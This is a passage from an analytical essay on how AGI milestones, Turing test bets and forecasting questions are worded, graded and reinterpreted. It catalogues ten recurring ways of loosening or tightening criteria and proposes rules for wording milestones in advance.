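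Traders on a related market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, have argued about whether applying the bet's rules literally might defeat their purpose. One thinks that Kurzweil should lose under the literal rules because no company will train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test demands. That argument looks weaker now that a prompt alone has made models pose convincingly as people, at least for 15 minutes. Another worry is that judges might recognise a machine because it is obviously cleverer than a person. The same trader recalls a suggestion that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because the machine was not "dumb enough", but rejects it because Kapor's original argument was about how hard it is to impersonate a human. The trader is right about the rules, which give credit only for seeming human.

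### The end of the Loebner Prize

The Kurzweil–Kapor rules provide for replacing everyone except the Long Now Foundation, which has to last until the bet is over. Forecasting questions about the Loebner Prize similarly depended on the prize continuing, but it ended before they were settled.

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, started the Loebner Prize in 1991. Each year the most humanlike program won a bronze medal. Loebner reserved a silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation, and a gold medal for one that could also handle sound and pictures. No program won the silver or gold medal, and the last contest took place in 2019.

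Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* opened in 2021. Only five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. In March 2025 the site resolved the question as "ambiguous", presumably because there was no longer a contest that awarded the medal. Programs had become much better at conversation by then, but the question also required that one receive the medal.

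The 791 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* gave a 60% chance. Judging by its title, the question concerns the test rather than the medal, so it could outlast the contest. Around the end of 2024, it was closed to new forecasts but not yet resolved.

### Four conditions for "weakly general AI"

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which Metaculus opened in January 2020, is the best-known question that depends on the Loebner Prize. Our World in Data (2023) kept a copy of the wording, which requires a single "unified" software system to meet four conditions that are all easy for a typical college-educated person. The question counts as answered on the date when somebody publicly describes such a system.

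People often say that only the last of the four is still outstanding. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 post making this claim by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI. The table shows his evidence next to the wording.

| Condition | What the wording requires | Model said to have met it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | GPT-4.5 | Whether a short test with lay judges is of that type |
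| Winograd schemas | At least 90% on a robust version | GPT-3 | GPT-3's score on a robust version was too low |
| Maths SAT | 75th percentile, working from images of the exam pages | GPT-4 | How many SAT exams the model may have trained on |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Learn to explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play | None | Whether any current model can do it |

The question asks for a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so it still applies even though the prize has ended. But the contest's organisers can no longer explain what that type is. Metaculus' administrators reviewed old transcripts, in which judges had asked the chatbots difficult questions about language. They concluded that the condition requires an adversarial test, in which reasonably well-informed judges try hard to expose the machine. By that reading, GPT-4.5 has not met the condition, because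 its judges were lay people who mostly made small talk. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had identified this condition as the hardest because it is the only adversarial one.

The administrators gave their reading well before anyone tested GPT-4.5 and based it on the contest's own practice, which weighs against any suspicion that they moved the goalposts. The word "reliably" is harder to defend, because nobody fixed a pass rate or a number of tests. Some people would call a model reliable if it wins 73% of its games, though 56% is arguably too low.

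A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to know that "it" is the trophy. GPT-3 came close to 90% on the original set of a few hundred schemas, but the question's example of a robust version is WinoGrande, a larger and harder set. GPT-3 scored about 78% on WinoGrande, by OpenAI's own figures. Other programs have since scored over 90%, so the ability exists, but Mollick was wrong to credit GPT-3 with it.

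The SAT condition requires a 75th-percentile score on the maths section. A score of 600 out of 800 was enough for that in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4. However, some copies of the question also require that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen too many. Outsiders can't check because companies don't publish their training data, so it may be impossible to show that any leading model meets this version of the condition, even though everybody treats it as settled.

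Mollick also credits three different models with meeting the three conditions, although the question requires a "unified" system, a word included to exclude a collection of specialised programs. The objection that no single system met every condition is much stronger for the game than for the three text conditions, where it is fairly weak because GPT-4.5 is newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4 and could very probably match them on schemas and SAT problems.

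### The Atari game nobody has finished with

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, which describes a trial of OpenAI's computer-using agent Operator, says that the question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020 and that only the requirements for a unified system and an Atari game have kept it open. It cites GPT-3 and Agent57, a Google DeepMind program that beat the standard human scores on 57 Atari games. But GPT-3 could not play a game from its images, and Agent57 could not hold a conversation and needed vastly more than 100 hours of play. Operator could at least attempt both tasks, but in the games it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours.

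Some forecasters take the opposite view of the question's spirit, and one thinks that without the Atari game the question would be far from AGI. They have a good case, because the other three conditions test what a system can already do, whereas this one tests whether it can learn something difficult in a limited time. Dropping this condition because it is the only one still unmet would be a clear case of charitable regrading.

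*Montezuma's Revenge* has nevertheless become a poor test, because it is famous among AI researchers and a language model has probably read descriptions of all 24 rooms. The model could therefore succeed with much less learning than the author intended. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of learning, and they suggest that it might succeed at this one too. But somebody has to run the game on a model that also passes the Turing test, and companies have little to gain from doing so because their customers have never asked about this 1984 game.

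When a trader opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the forecast on Anthony's Metaculus question was 18 October 2025. By late October 2025, it had moved to 17 October 2027. The date slipped by two years while models were improving rapidly, which makes sense if forecasters were thinking about the question's conditions rather than the label "weak AGI".

The Manifold market asked whether "industry experts" would agree in retrospect that AI had reached weak AGI, instead of using the four Metaculus conditions. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased. Another bet against it because of the Atari game and unified system requirements, which were part of the Metaculus question but not the Manifold one.

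The Metaculus question was apparently still open in November 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that tracks public predictions, did not list it among the five forecasts settled by 4 September. Two months later, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) still linked news to it, including a report of a model that reads and writes the internal settings of neural networks. That skill is impressive, but it is not part of any of the question's four conditions. Even people who keep careful records can start judging news by the words "general AI" instead of the conditions.

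### A stricter question and a looser one

Metaculus also has a harder question about when the first general AI system will arrive, without the word "weakly". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the wording of March 2026, when the forecast was September 2032. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, which may include images and sound and in which judges are instructed to ask difficult questions. Given a suitable robot body, it must also be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Finally, it must average at least 90% on a large set of academic questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and do well on a programming test.

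The Metaculus question is designed to remain usable over time. It links to an archived copy of the car's assembly guide and accepts an equivalent model if the Ferrari goes out of production. It also doesn't depend on any contest, since Metaculus' administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed.

It handles "reliably" oddly, however. The system must be "able to reliably pass" the Turing test, but a single successful demonstration is enough. This settles the matter by making the word nearly meaningless. Take a machine that passes such a test one time in four. If developers arrange ten independent tests, the chance of at least one success is

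1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

The nine or fewer failures would not count against it, so a determined developer could meet the condition with a machine that usually fails.

A version of the question on Manifold can resolve if someone demonstrates a system that meets all the conditions, if a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them, or if a committee votes that a system meets them. The question's author sits on the committee and chooses its other two members, both AI experts. Accepting the developers' statement avoids waiting for someone to build a model car, but it brings back the problem of companies certifying their own AGI. Brockman's "I do think we're there" would not be enough, because he was not talking about these conditions.

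Some people doubt that even this question deserves its title. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* takes bets on whether the market's author will feel comfortable using the term AGI for a system that meets the Metaculus conditions. The price implied a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but only seven people had traded, so the figure means little. Still, the market is a bet that a system will meet the written conditions without being what they were meant to identify, and one person's feeling decides the outcome.

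Traders in Manifold's *AGI When?* market bet on the year in which an AI system capable of passing a "high quality, adversarial Turing test" will exist. The criteria are "still in draft form", and the site may update them to match the spirit of the question, so traders are betting partly on how the rules will change.

The market's description refers traders to two other tests for guidance: the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett about a long, informed and adversarial test. Under Barnett's rules, a machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, which means one person in a group of five. In the Kurzweil–Kapor test, the machine has to do at least as well as two of the three human participants. A machine could pass one test and fail the other, and the description does not specify which result would count.

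Traders have filled gaps in the market's description with their own ideas. When one posted GPT-4.5's result, another replied that a high-quality test needs AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as human foils, and hours for each interview. That is a sensible test, but the description doesn't require the foils to have doctorates. Another trader asked who would run the test and learned that nobody seemed to have planned one. Another had been buying shares in every year after 2025 before realising that the list ended at 2049, and worried about losing everything if the answer was 2051. The site explained that the 2049 option would include later years.

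Clarifying a question's criteria helps everybody if it happens before anyone knows the answer. The risk is that whoever can clarify the criteria then can also change them afterwards, when traders who have lost money will argue that the spirit of the question supports their side.

### Questions that were easier to settle

Some AI questions have caused far less trouble because an institution with its own rules and graders was already going to answer them. People had bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Before the 2025 contest, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving an earlier contest's problems, if it hadn't seen them. The argument mattered less once Google DeepMind's model scored 35 points out of 42 in the 2025 contest, enough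 for gold. AI Forecast Ledger marked the gold-medal forecast as a hit, the only one among its five settled forecasts.

Bets on named benchmarks can also resist reinterpretation. On Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one bettor wrote before the deadline that they would very probably lose. He admitted that he had expected slower progress and had not thought carefully about the milestones, since past trends already pointed to a loss. He did not suggest that the benchmarks meant something else. He thought they could avoid losing only if people stopped publishing results on the benchmarks, which is how the Loebner question ended.

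Strict grading doesn't help when a prediction is too vague to grade. Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes the annual State of AI Report, grades predictions that have several conditions on all of them. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that Benaich gave the previous year's ten predictions two hits, five partial hits and three misses, a much less flattering record than most forecasters give themselves. Yet the last prediction in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", with no definition.

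Lee contrasts this with a panel of experts and forecasters assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. Its median forecast for AGI was 2050. The two dates are 23 years apart, but nobody can work out how much of the gap comes from disagreement about AI and how much from different definitions of AGI.

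### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The ten tasks that Gary Marcus cited against Huang come from his bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. At these odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above

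20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 91%.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both have promised to donate their stakes no matter who wins, so the winner mainly gains the right to choose the charity.

They would expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks. An AI has to follow a new film, follow a novel, write short biographies and obituaries without making things up, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two more tasks, writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require professional skill. The remaining four are extremely demanding: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

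The code and proof tasks go back to a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), other experts raised the stake to $500,000, and a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's. Musk never answered, so the bet was never made.

To meet the bet's threshold of eight tasks out of ten, AI must do at least two of the four hardest, even if it does all six of the easier ones. One could be the conversion of proofs, but the other would have to be a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize-winning quality. The outcome will therefore probably depend on how the word "calibre" is interpreted, which is as open to taste as the "considerable aesthetic value" in Simon's prediction about computer music.

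Marcus and Brundage leave such questions to a panel of judges they both accept. The judges have broad discretion, can consult anybody, and may take months. They may also count a task that no AI has done, if an AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This rule would solve the problem of the neglected Atari game, but it requires the judges to estimate what somebody could have built, which is harder than checking what a machine did.

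Under the bet's rules, ten completely different programs do not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed within the cost limits. This seems closer to how people use AI than Metaculus' requirement of a "unified" system, though reasonable judges could disagree about when a tailored system becomes a different program.

The bettors have already changed the wording twice. They added that the biographies and obituaries should match those in The New York Times in length and quality. Then the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, and they limited it to proofs that rely on results already in computer-checked libraries, or within a few pages of them. The exact number of pages is still "TBA". Under the amended version, an AI has to convert the proofs in all 20 of 20 papers. The narrower choice of papers makes the task easier, but the pass mark is severe. A system that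 succeeds with 95% of papers would convert all 20 only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time. The Metaculus question on general AI lets one success stand for reliability, while here a single failure is fatal.

Both amendments are on record and Marcus and Brundage agreed to them, so neither can accuse the other of rewriting the bet.

Brundage is far behind by Marcus's count. In September 2026 Marcus credited GPT-6 Astra with only one or two of the ten tasks, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. He had forecast that no single system would solve more than four in 2025, as *2025 in AI predictions* records. Marcus has a stake in the bet, and his count may be low. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for the video-game task, and its formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof is directly relevant to the proof-conversion task. However, formalising one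 proof does not show that Astra would succeed on 20 out of 20, nor does one legal brief without invented cases show that the next will have none.

The bet's wording also leaves open whether the Navier–Stokes proof counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery. A judge could say that it does, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and the proof answered a famous question rather than shifting a paradigm. The panel would also have to decide whether Astra and the internal model that found the proof are separate systems. The judges do not need to settle any of this until after 31 December 2027, and by then a single model may have made the question of separate systems irrelevant.

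## The moves that recur, and when rereading a milestone is justified

Marcus and Brundage changed the terms of their bet by agreement, but most milestones have no second party, so whoever judges whether one has been reached can change its terms alone. Ten moves account for nearly all the reinterpretations from Simon's predictions to GPT-6 Astra. Each makes a milestone easier to reach and has a stricter counterpart that makes it harder.

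### Ten moves and the parts they change

Some moves replace the whole criterion. One is to treat a forecast of what machines will manage by some date as the definition of success, as the organisers of the Royal Society test did with Turing's figures for about 2000. The stricter version treats a predicted consequence of success as a requirement for it, for example by denying that AI translates as well as people on the grounds that publishers still hire translators.

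One recurring move is to keep a familiar word but change its definition. At the launch of Astra, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", in remarks that Siegler quotes, and then welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, explained the claim to readers using the definition in OpenAI's charter. Much of the claim's significance came from that older definition, which a reporter had supplied. People can also make the definition stricter until AGI means something close to superintelligence, as Agüera y Arcas complains.

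Lowering the threshold means accepting a lower score or a smaller amount than the wording requires, as Kurzweil did when he insisted that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used" in 2009. Toby Walsh raised the threshold by asking whether Astra had matched *all* human cognitive capabilities.

A lenient grader can count a prediction as a hit when it was only nearly right or nearly on time, as with Kurzweil's "essentially correct" predictions. A strict grader can fail a prediction over a detail that hardly affects its substance. Crocker's objection that Deep Blue never held the chess title comes close to this, though the word "champion" supports his objection.

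Choosing a weak human comparison means measuring the machine against people who are easier to beat than the claim's wording suggests. GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam seems to have depended on a comparison group that included many people who had already failed once. The stricter counterpart is to compare it only with those who passed. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define AGI at all, because people differ so much in abilities, schooling and access to tools. That is a good argument against using the phrase on its own, but not against a specific claim such as "as good as the median of these 500 adults at these tasks". Only wording of that kind lets anyone show that a grader has switched to a weaker group.

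Easing the conditions means giving a less demanding test. For example, judges had only five minutes to divide between the chatbot Eugene Goostman and a person. Harnad's requirement that a system be able to serve as a lifelong pen-pal makes the conditions stricter. Changing the test set-up means giving the system software, tools or computing power that the rules don't allow, such as the adapter used with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Rejecting Astra's score because of the cost of the run would be a stricter treatment of the set-up.

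Some people credit a model with what it could do in a set-up that nobody has built. They say the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and needs only the right scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. Todd replies in *Do we already have AGI?* that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if the scaffolding doesn't exist yet, neither does AGI. He is right unless the terms set in advance allow for unbuilt scaffolding, as Marcus and Brundage's do.

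Treating a test score as proof of the ability the test is named after replaces the task the system did with a broader one. For example, Alibaba's system picked out short stretches of text on SQuAD, and the company announced that machines had surpassed people at reading comprehension. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as a model's capabilities. This skips the step of showing construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues divide this into several questions, such as whether the test covers every important part of the ability and whether its scores agree with those of similar tests. SQuAD covers reading comprehension poorly, since finding a phrase in a paragraph is only part of reading. The stricter counterpart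 is to reject a valid score because the system lacks the ability, for example by saying that Deep Blue didn't understand chess and so hadn't really won.

One recurring move is to combine the best results of different models as if one model had produced them all. Mollick did this when he credited three models with meeting conditions that Metaculus had set for one. The reverse is to attribute an old system's failures to a new one, for instance by citing GPT-5's lack of long-term memory as a fact about Astra.

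One move is to let whoever announces a milestone decide whether AI has reached it. Brockman did this with Astra. He left users free to disagree, as Fried reports, but gave them no test to decide with. A claimant may also prefer to say no. Aguilera Briones observes that a definition based on economic value lets the same firm say that AGI has arrived when it is raising money and that it hasn't when it wants to avoid regulation. Letting an opponent judge is no better, so Marcus's own count of the tasks in his bet also calls for caution.

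The table shows how these moves apply to five cases. "Looser" and "stricter" mean somebody read the milestone more loosely or more strictly than its wording supports, and "both" means both happened. "Gap" means the wording left the point open, so somebody had to fill it in.

| Move | Part changed | Goostman | Kurzweil's grades | Deep Blue | Translation parity | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
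| Prediction as criterion | Whole criterion | looser | – | – | – | – |
| New definition, same word | Whole criterion | – | looser | – | – | both |
| Threshold | Threshold | both | looser | – | – | stricter |
| Nearly right or on time | Threshold or deadline | looser | looser | looser | – | – |
| Human comparison | Comparison group | looser | – | – | gap | gap |
| Conditions | Test conditions | both | – | – | gap | – |
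| Test set-up | Test conditions | – | – | – | – | looser |
| From score to ability | Task | – | – | stricter | – | looser |
| Pooled results | System | – | – | – | – | looser |
| Claimant judges | Adjudicator | – | gap | – | gap | gap |

Deep Blue, the usual example of moved goalposts, has only one "stricter" in its column, and translation parity has only gaps.

A single argument can combine several moves. Aguilera Briones examines a common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also uses a well-educated adult as the standard, but requires a system to match that adult in all ten areas of cognition. People who make the argument keep this demanding comparison but drop the requirement to meet it in every area, and they choose the tasks after seeing what the systems can do.

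### When the original wording was flawed

Sometimes a result shows that the criterion was bad. In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses ambiguous pronouns to test common sense. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that, on the original 285 examples, the first system to do better than chance scored 57.1% in 2018, and a language model trained further on such problems scored 90.1% a year later. The paper argues that systems could exploit weaknesses in the test without having the intelligence it was meant to detect.

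Researchers proposed harder versions, some of which also required the system to choose the right explanation for its answer from a list. An explanation in the system's own words would be harder to fake but also harder to grade, and easy grading was one of the challenge's main attractions.

None of this was moving the goalposts as long as researchers admitted that machines had passed the old test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) admitted it in the title of their paper, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Gary Marcus, whom people often accuse of moving goalposts, co-wrote the paper. They describe the test sentences as ones that "seem to require" common-sense knowledge. By writing "seem", they accept the score but no longer infer common sense from it.

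A flaw can also justify a looser reading. Shankar and colleagues, for example, accepted any correct label for an ImageNet photograph, whether a person or a machine gave it.

Anyone who dislikes a result can call the criterion flawed, but it should be possible to describe a real flaw without mentioning who passed. One example is an image-labeling test that accepts only "dog" for a photograph showing both a dog and a sofa. Saying that a test must be too easy because a machine passed it does not identify a flaw in this way, although a surprising pass is a good reason to look for one.

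### Vagueness near the destination

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares talk of AGI to driving to the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a precise enough destination for a driver setting out from the other side of the country, but it is too vague near the end of the drive, because San Francisco and San Jose are about an hour apart. On this view, a person who was content with the term "AGI" in 2010 and asks "which definition?" in 2026 isn't moving the goalposts, because the answer has only now begun to matter.

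Toner similarly calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which was useful to point at from a distance but misleads people once AI is inside it. She adds that because AI's abilities are very uneven, years may pass between its meeting one definition of AGI and meeting another. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

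The comparison justifies asking for a more exact address, but not picking San Jose on arrival in San Francisco and insisting that San Jose was always the destination. It also partly supports people who declare AGI early, since a driver who has reached San Francisco is in the Bay Area.

Irving's point also applies better to conversation than to commitments. A driver who has promised to meet somebody needs the address before setting out. AGI seemed far away in 2019, when Microsoft and OpenAI made their rights depend on it, but they already needed a precise definition.

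### What someone from the past would have said

Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, argues that someone from seven years ago would have called today's models AGI. The Decoder quotes a similar remark in which he imagines getting the current models five or ten years earlier. If he is right, people who deny that AGI has arrived seem to have raised their standards without noticing.

Whether people who now deny that a machine is AGI have raised the standard depends on why someone from the past would have called it AGI. If that person meant the opposite of a narrow program, as Legg and Goertzel did, they would have applied their own definition correctly, and anyone who now rejects the label is using a stricter one. But if they meant a machine that could do nearly any office job, they might have seen it write an essay and fix a program and assumed it could do the rest of the job,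 because a person who can do those things usually can. In that case they would have misjudged the machine, and correcting them later doesn't change the standard.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He would have been wrong. He had thought that general understanding, reasoning and learning from a few examples would be enough for AGI, but models acquired these abilities and still could not replace most office workers. He concludes that intelligence and labour involve more than he had realised, so some shifting of the goalposts is justified. He suggests defining AGI as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

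Patel's evidence is that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, while AI companies took in a tiny fraction of that. One objection is that businesses are slow to adopt new technology. Patel answers with Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, and that a model with human abilities should fit in faster still, since it could read a company's files in minutes. This is persuasive for a model that is like a skilled worker, but weaker for one that can do 80% of a job, because a company may have to reorganise the work before such a model earns much. Until then, the model's revenue will understate its ability. Patel was also writing about the models of 2025, and those of December 2026 can do far more.

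His argument still shows that a past observer's reaction to a demonstration is partly a guess about what else the machine can do, a point Vinyals's argument leaves out.

### Three checks on a rereading

Three questions help to separate a fair rereading from a convenient one:

- Did the person state the change before they knew the result?
- Would they accept the same change if it had gone against them?
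- Does the change fit the purpose that people gave for the milestone when they set it?

The question about accepting the opposite outcome has some experimental support. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In a review of research on how people interpret evidence, MacCoun (1998) describes the instruction as asking people how they would have rated a study if its results had been the opposite, and warns that no such technique removes bias completely.

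In an experiment by Ditto and Lopez, described in MacCoun's review, students took a test for a fictitious enzyme, and those who got a bad result were more than twice as likely to retest themselves as those who got a good one. Zeng and colleagues did something similar on ARC-AGI-3 when they reran the low-scoring games and kept the better scores. Their 99% would presumably have been lower if they had also rerun the high-scoring games and kept the worse scores.

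But treating good and bad news differently can be reasonable. Let a be the cost of wrongly saying that AI has reached a milestone, and b the cost of wrongly saying that it hasn't. A standard result that MacCoun cites from decision theory is that a person should say "reached" only if their confidence is above

p* = a / (a + b).

For an investor who must pay out when AGI arrives, a false "yes" might be four times as bad as a false "no", so p* = 4/5 = 80%. For a regulator who fears missing a dangerous system, the ratio might be reversed, so p* = 1/5 = 20%. If both are 60% confident, the regulator should act and the investor should wait, even though they agree about the criterion and the evidence. MacCoun points out that the consequences of an error can justify different verdicts but not different views of how strong the evidence is. Because two honest people can need different amounts of proof,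 the check has to be on how someone reads the criterion and the evidence.

### A loosening and a tightening

Kurzweil's allowance of a year or two for late predictions is a loosening. It fails the first check because he applied it when grading his predictions for 2009, after that year was over. It probably fails the second too. If a machine passed the Turing test under the rules of his bet a year before the deadline, Kapor, who bet that none would, could say he was only a year out and so "essentially correct". Kurzweil would probably disagree, though nobody has asked him. The third check is less clear because Kurzweil uses his predictions both to choose launch dates for inventions and to describe the course of technology over decades. Two years matter a great deal for the first purpose but little for the second.

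Patel's new standard for AGI is a tightening, and it fails the first check because he raised it after seeing what the models could do. He warns readers that he expects to raise it again. He predicts that by 2030 models will have improved greatly at learning on the job, and that he will be saying AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". This is unusually candid, but he doesn't specify those requirements, so nobody could use them to grade a model in 2030.

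Patel does better on the second check. Suppose models had done badly on reasoning tests, but companies had used them to automate nearly all office work. His definition doesn't mention reasoning tests, so he would have to call those models AGI, and nothing in his essay suggests he would refuse. He also concedes that current models have in many ways surpassed what he would once have called AGI.

The third check is inconclusive because AGI has never had a single purpose. A standard based on jobs suits Patel's purpose, which is to know when AI will transform the economy, but not Legg and Goertzel's, which was to contrast AGI with narrow AI. The same problem arose around the start of 2026, when the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence disagreed and asked for clearer milestones. Todd suggests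 that definitions exist to pick out important concepts, so calling a model AGI is useful if it draws attention to something that matters. By that standard, two people can both be right to use different definitions if each says which one they mean.

The first check can show that nobody changed a rule to fit the result, but readers still have to assess whether the rule was good. Segersven and Henttonen's rule for their Finnish Turing test passes because they registered it in advance, even though it favoured the machine when there were few judges. The fairer marking of ImageNet fails because it came five years after Microsoft's announcement, yet it was an improvement.

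## How to word a milestone in advance

### The clairvoyance test

Whoever sets a milestone can prevent many disputes by checking its wording before there is a result to argue about. Decision analysts, who help people choose under uncertainty, use a check called the clairvoyance test. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every measurable fact about the past and future but has no judgement. A milestone is well worded if the clairvoyant could say whether AI will reach it without asking what any word means.

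"AI can do remote work at human level" is too vague a milestone. A clairvoyant who knew every file that AI systems will ever produce, and what clients will pay for each one, would still have to ask which work, which humans and how good the results must be. A single verb can also be too vague. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" A press release, a testing permit and a first paying passenger could each count as expanding, and they may come months apart.

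Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the test and advise replacing a question that fails it with several specific ones. For example, "Will the US decline as a world power?" becomes separate questions about its GDP ranking, the dollar's place in foreign reserves and the size of the national debt.

A milestone can pass the clairvoyance test and still be a bad one. The clairvoyant could say whether a certain score will appear on a leaderboard, even if the score measures nothing anyone cares about.

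### Eight drafting rules

1. Fix all seven parts of the milestone: the system, task, test conditions, human comparison group, threshold, deadline and adjudicator. Otherwise the grader has to fill the gaps after seeing the result.
2. Name one system and the test set-up it may use, so that nobody can combine the best results of several systems or add tools later.
3. Say how the testers will recruit, pay and measure the human comparison group, because "human level" can otherwise mean almost any score.
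4. Choose an adjudicator who gains nothing from either verdict, and name a replacement in case the milestone outlasts the adjudicator.
5. Say what happens if the test disappears or its questions leak. A milestone tied to a defunct test is impossible to reach, and a leak can make it too easy.
6. Decide how to count near misses, including late results, rounded scores and unfinished tests, before anyone has a reason to be generous.
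7. Allow amendments only before there are results, and keep the old wording on record, so that readers can check that nobody fitted the rule to the outcome.
8. State what success would show and what it would not, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3. Repeating the caveat after a success is then not moving the goalposts.

The milestone has to specify the permitted effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, describes results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether AI-written code is good enough to add to a real project. Anthropic compared its own model at the "Xhigh" setting with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at "Medium". Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at "High" and $44.70 at "Max", yet it scored lower at "Max" than at the cheaper "Xhigh". A milestone that names only "Fable 5.2" therefore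 leaves the grader several scores to choose from.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models know about chemistry and biology, offers a useful checklist for human baselines. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers also have to justify using a different summary measure for people than for the model, which would have exposed the mismatch between the human and machine figures at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. If there is no human baseline, they have to explain why.

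*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports by three AI developers with this standard. The developers included many of the details inconsistently and a few not at all. The reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard, so the companies were not breaking any promise. But their omissions suggest that whoever writes a milestone should require these details in advance, because companies may not volunteer them.

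To guard against changing the rules after a result, scientists preregister their studies by filing a dated plan before they collect data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a similar step for AI tests, with a plan and readiness checks that outsiders can verify before the test runs. Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question once it is open because people have already made forecasts on the old wording. *Guidelines*, written for a dictionary of AI forecasting terms, borrows version numbers from software so that forecasters can show which wording a forecast refers to. This would suit AGI well, since a person could say "AGI by the 2018 charter" and nobody could quietly substitute a later definition.

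### How many games a Turing test needs

A preregistered rule can still be a bad one. The rule preregistered for the Finnish Turing test favoured the machine when there were few games. If a test is meant to show equality, its designers need to state the largest difference they are willing to ignore.

Suppose that a machine counts as equal to people in a three-party test if its true win rate is at least 45%. The designers accept a 5% risk of passing a machine whose true rate is only 45%, and want an 80% chance of passing one whose true rate is 50%. The number of games they need is approximately

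n = (z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the true win rate of 50%, d is the gap between that rate and the limit, and z₁ and z₂ are values from the normal distribution that correspond to the two chances. For a one-sided 5% risk z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance z₂ is 0.842. This gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 620.

If the limit is 40%, d doubles to 0.10 and the number of games falls to about 155. Halving the gap quadruples the number of games.

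In the larger test, the machine would have to win at least 300 of the 620 games, or 48.4%. This is less than half because the test only has to rule out a win rate of 45%. By the same formula, the 36 games in Finland could reliably rule out only win rates below about 29%.

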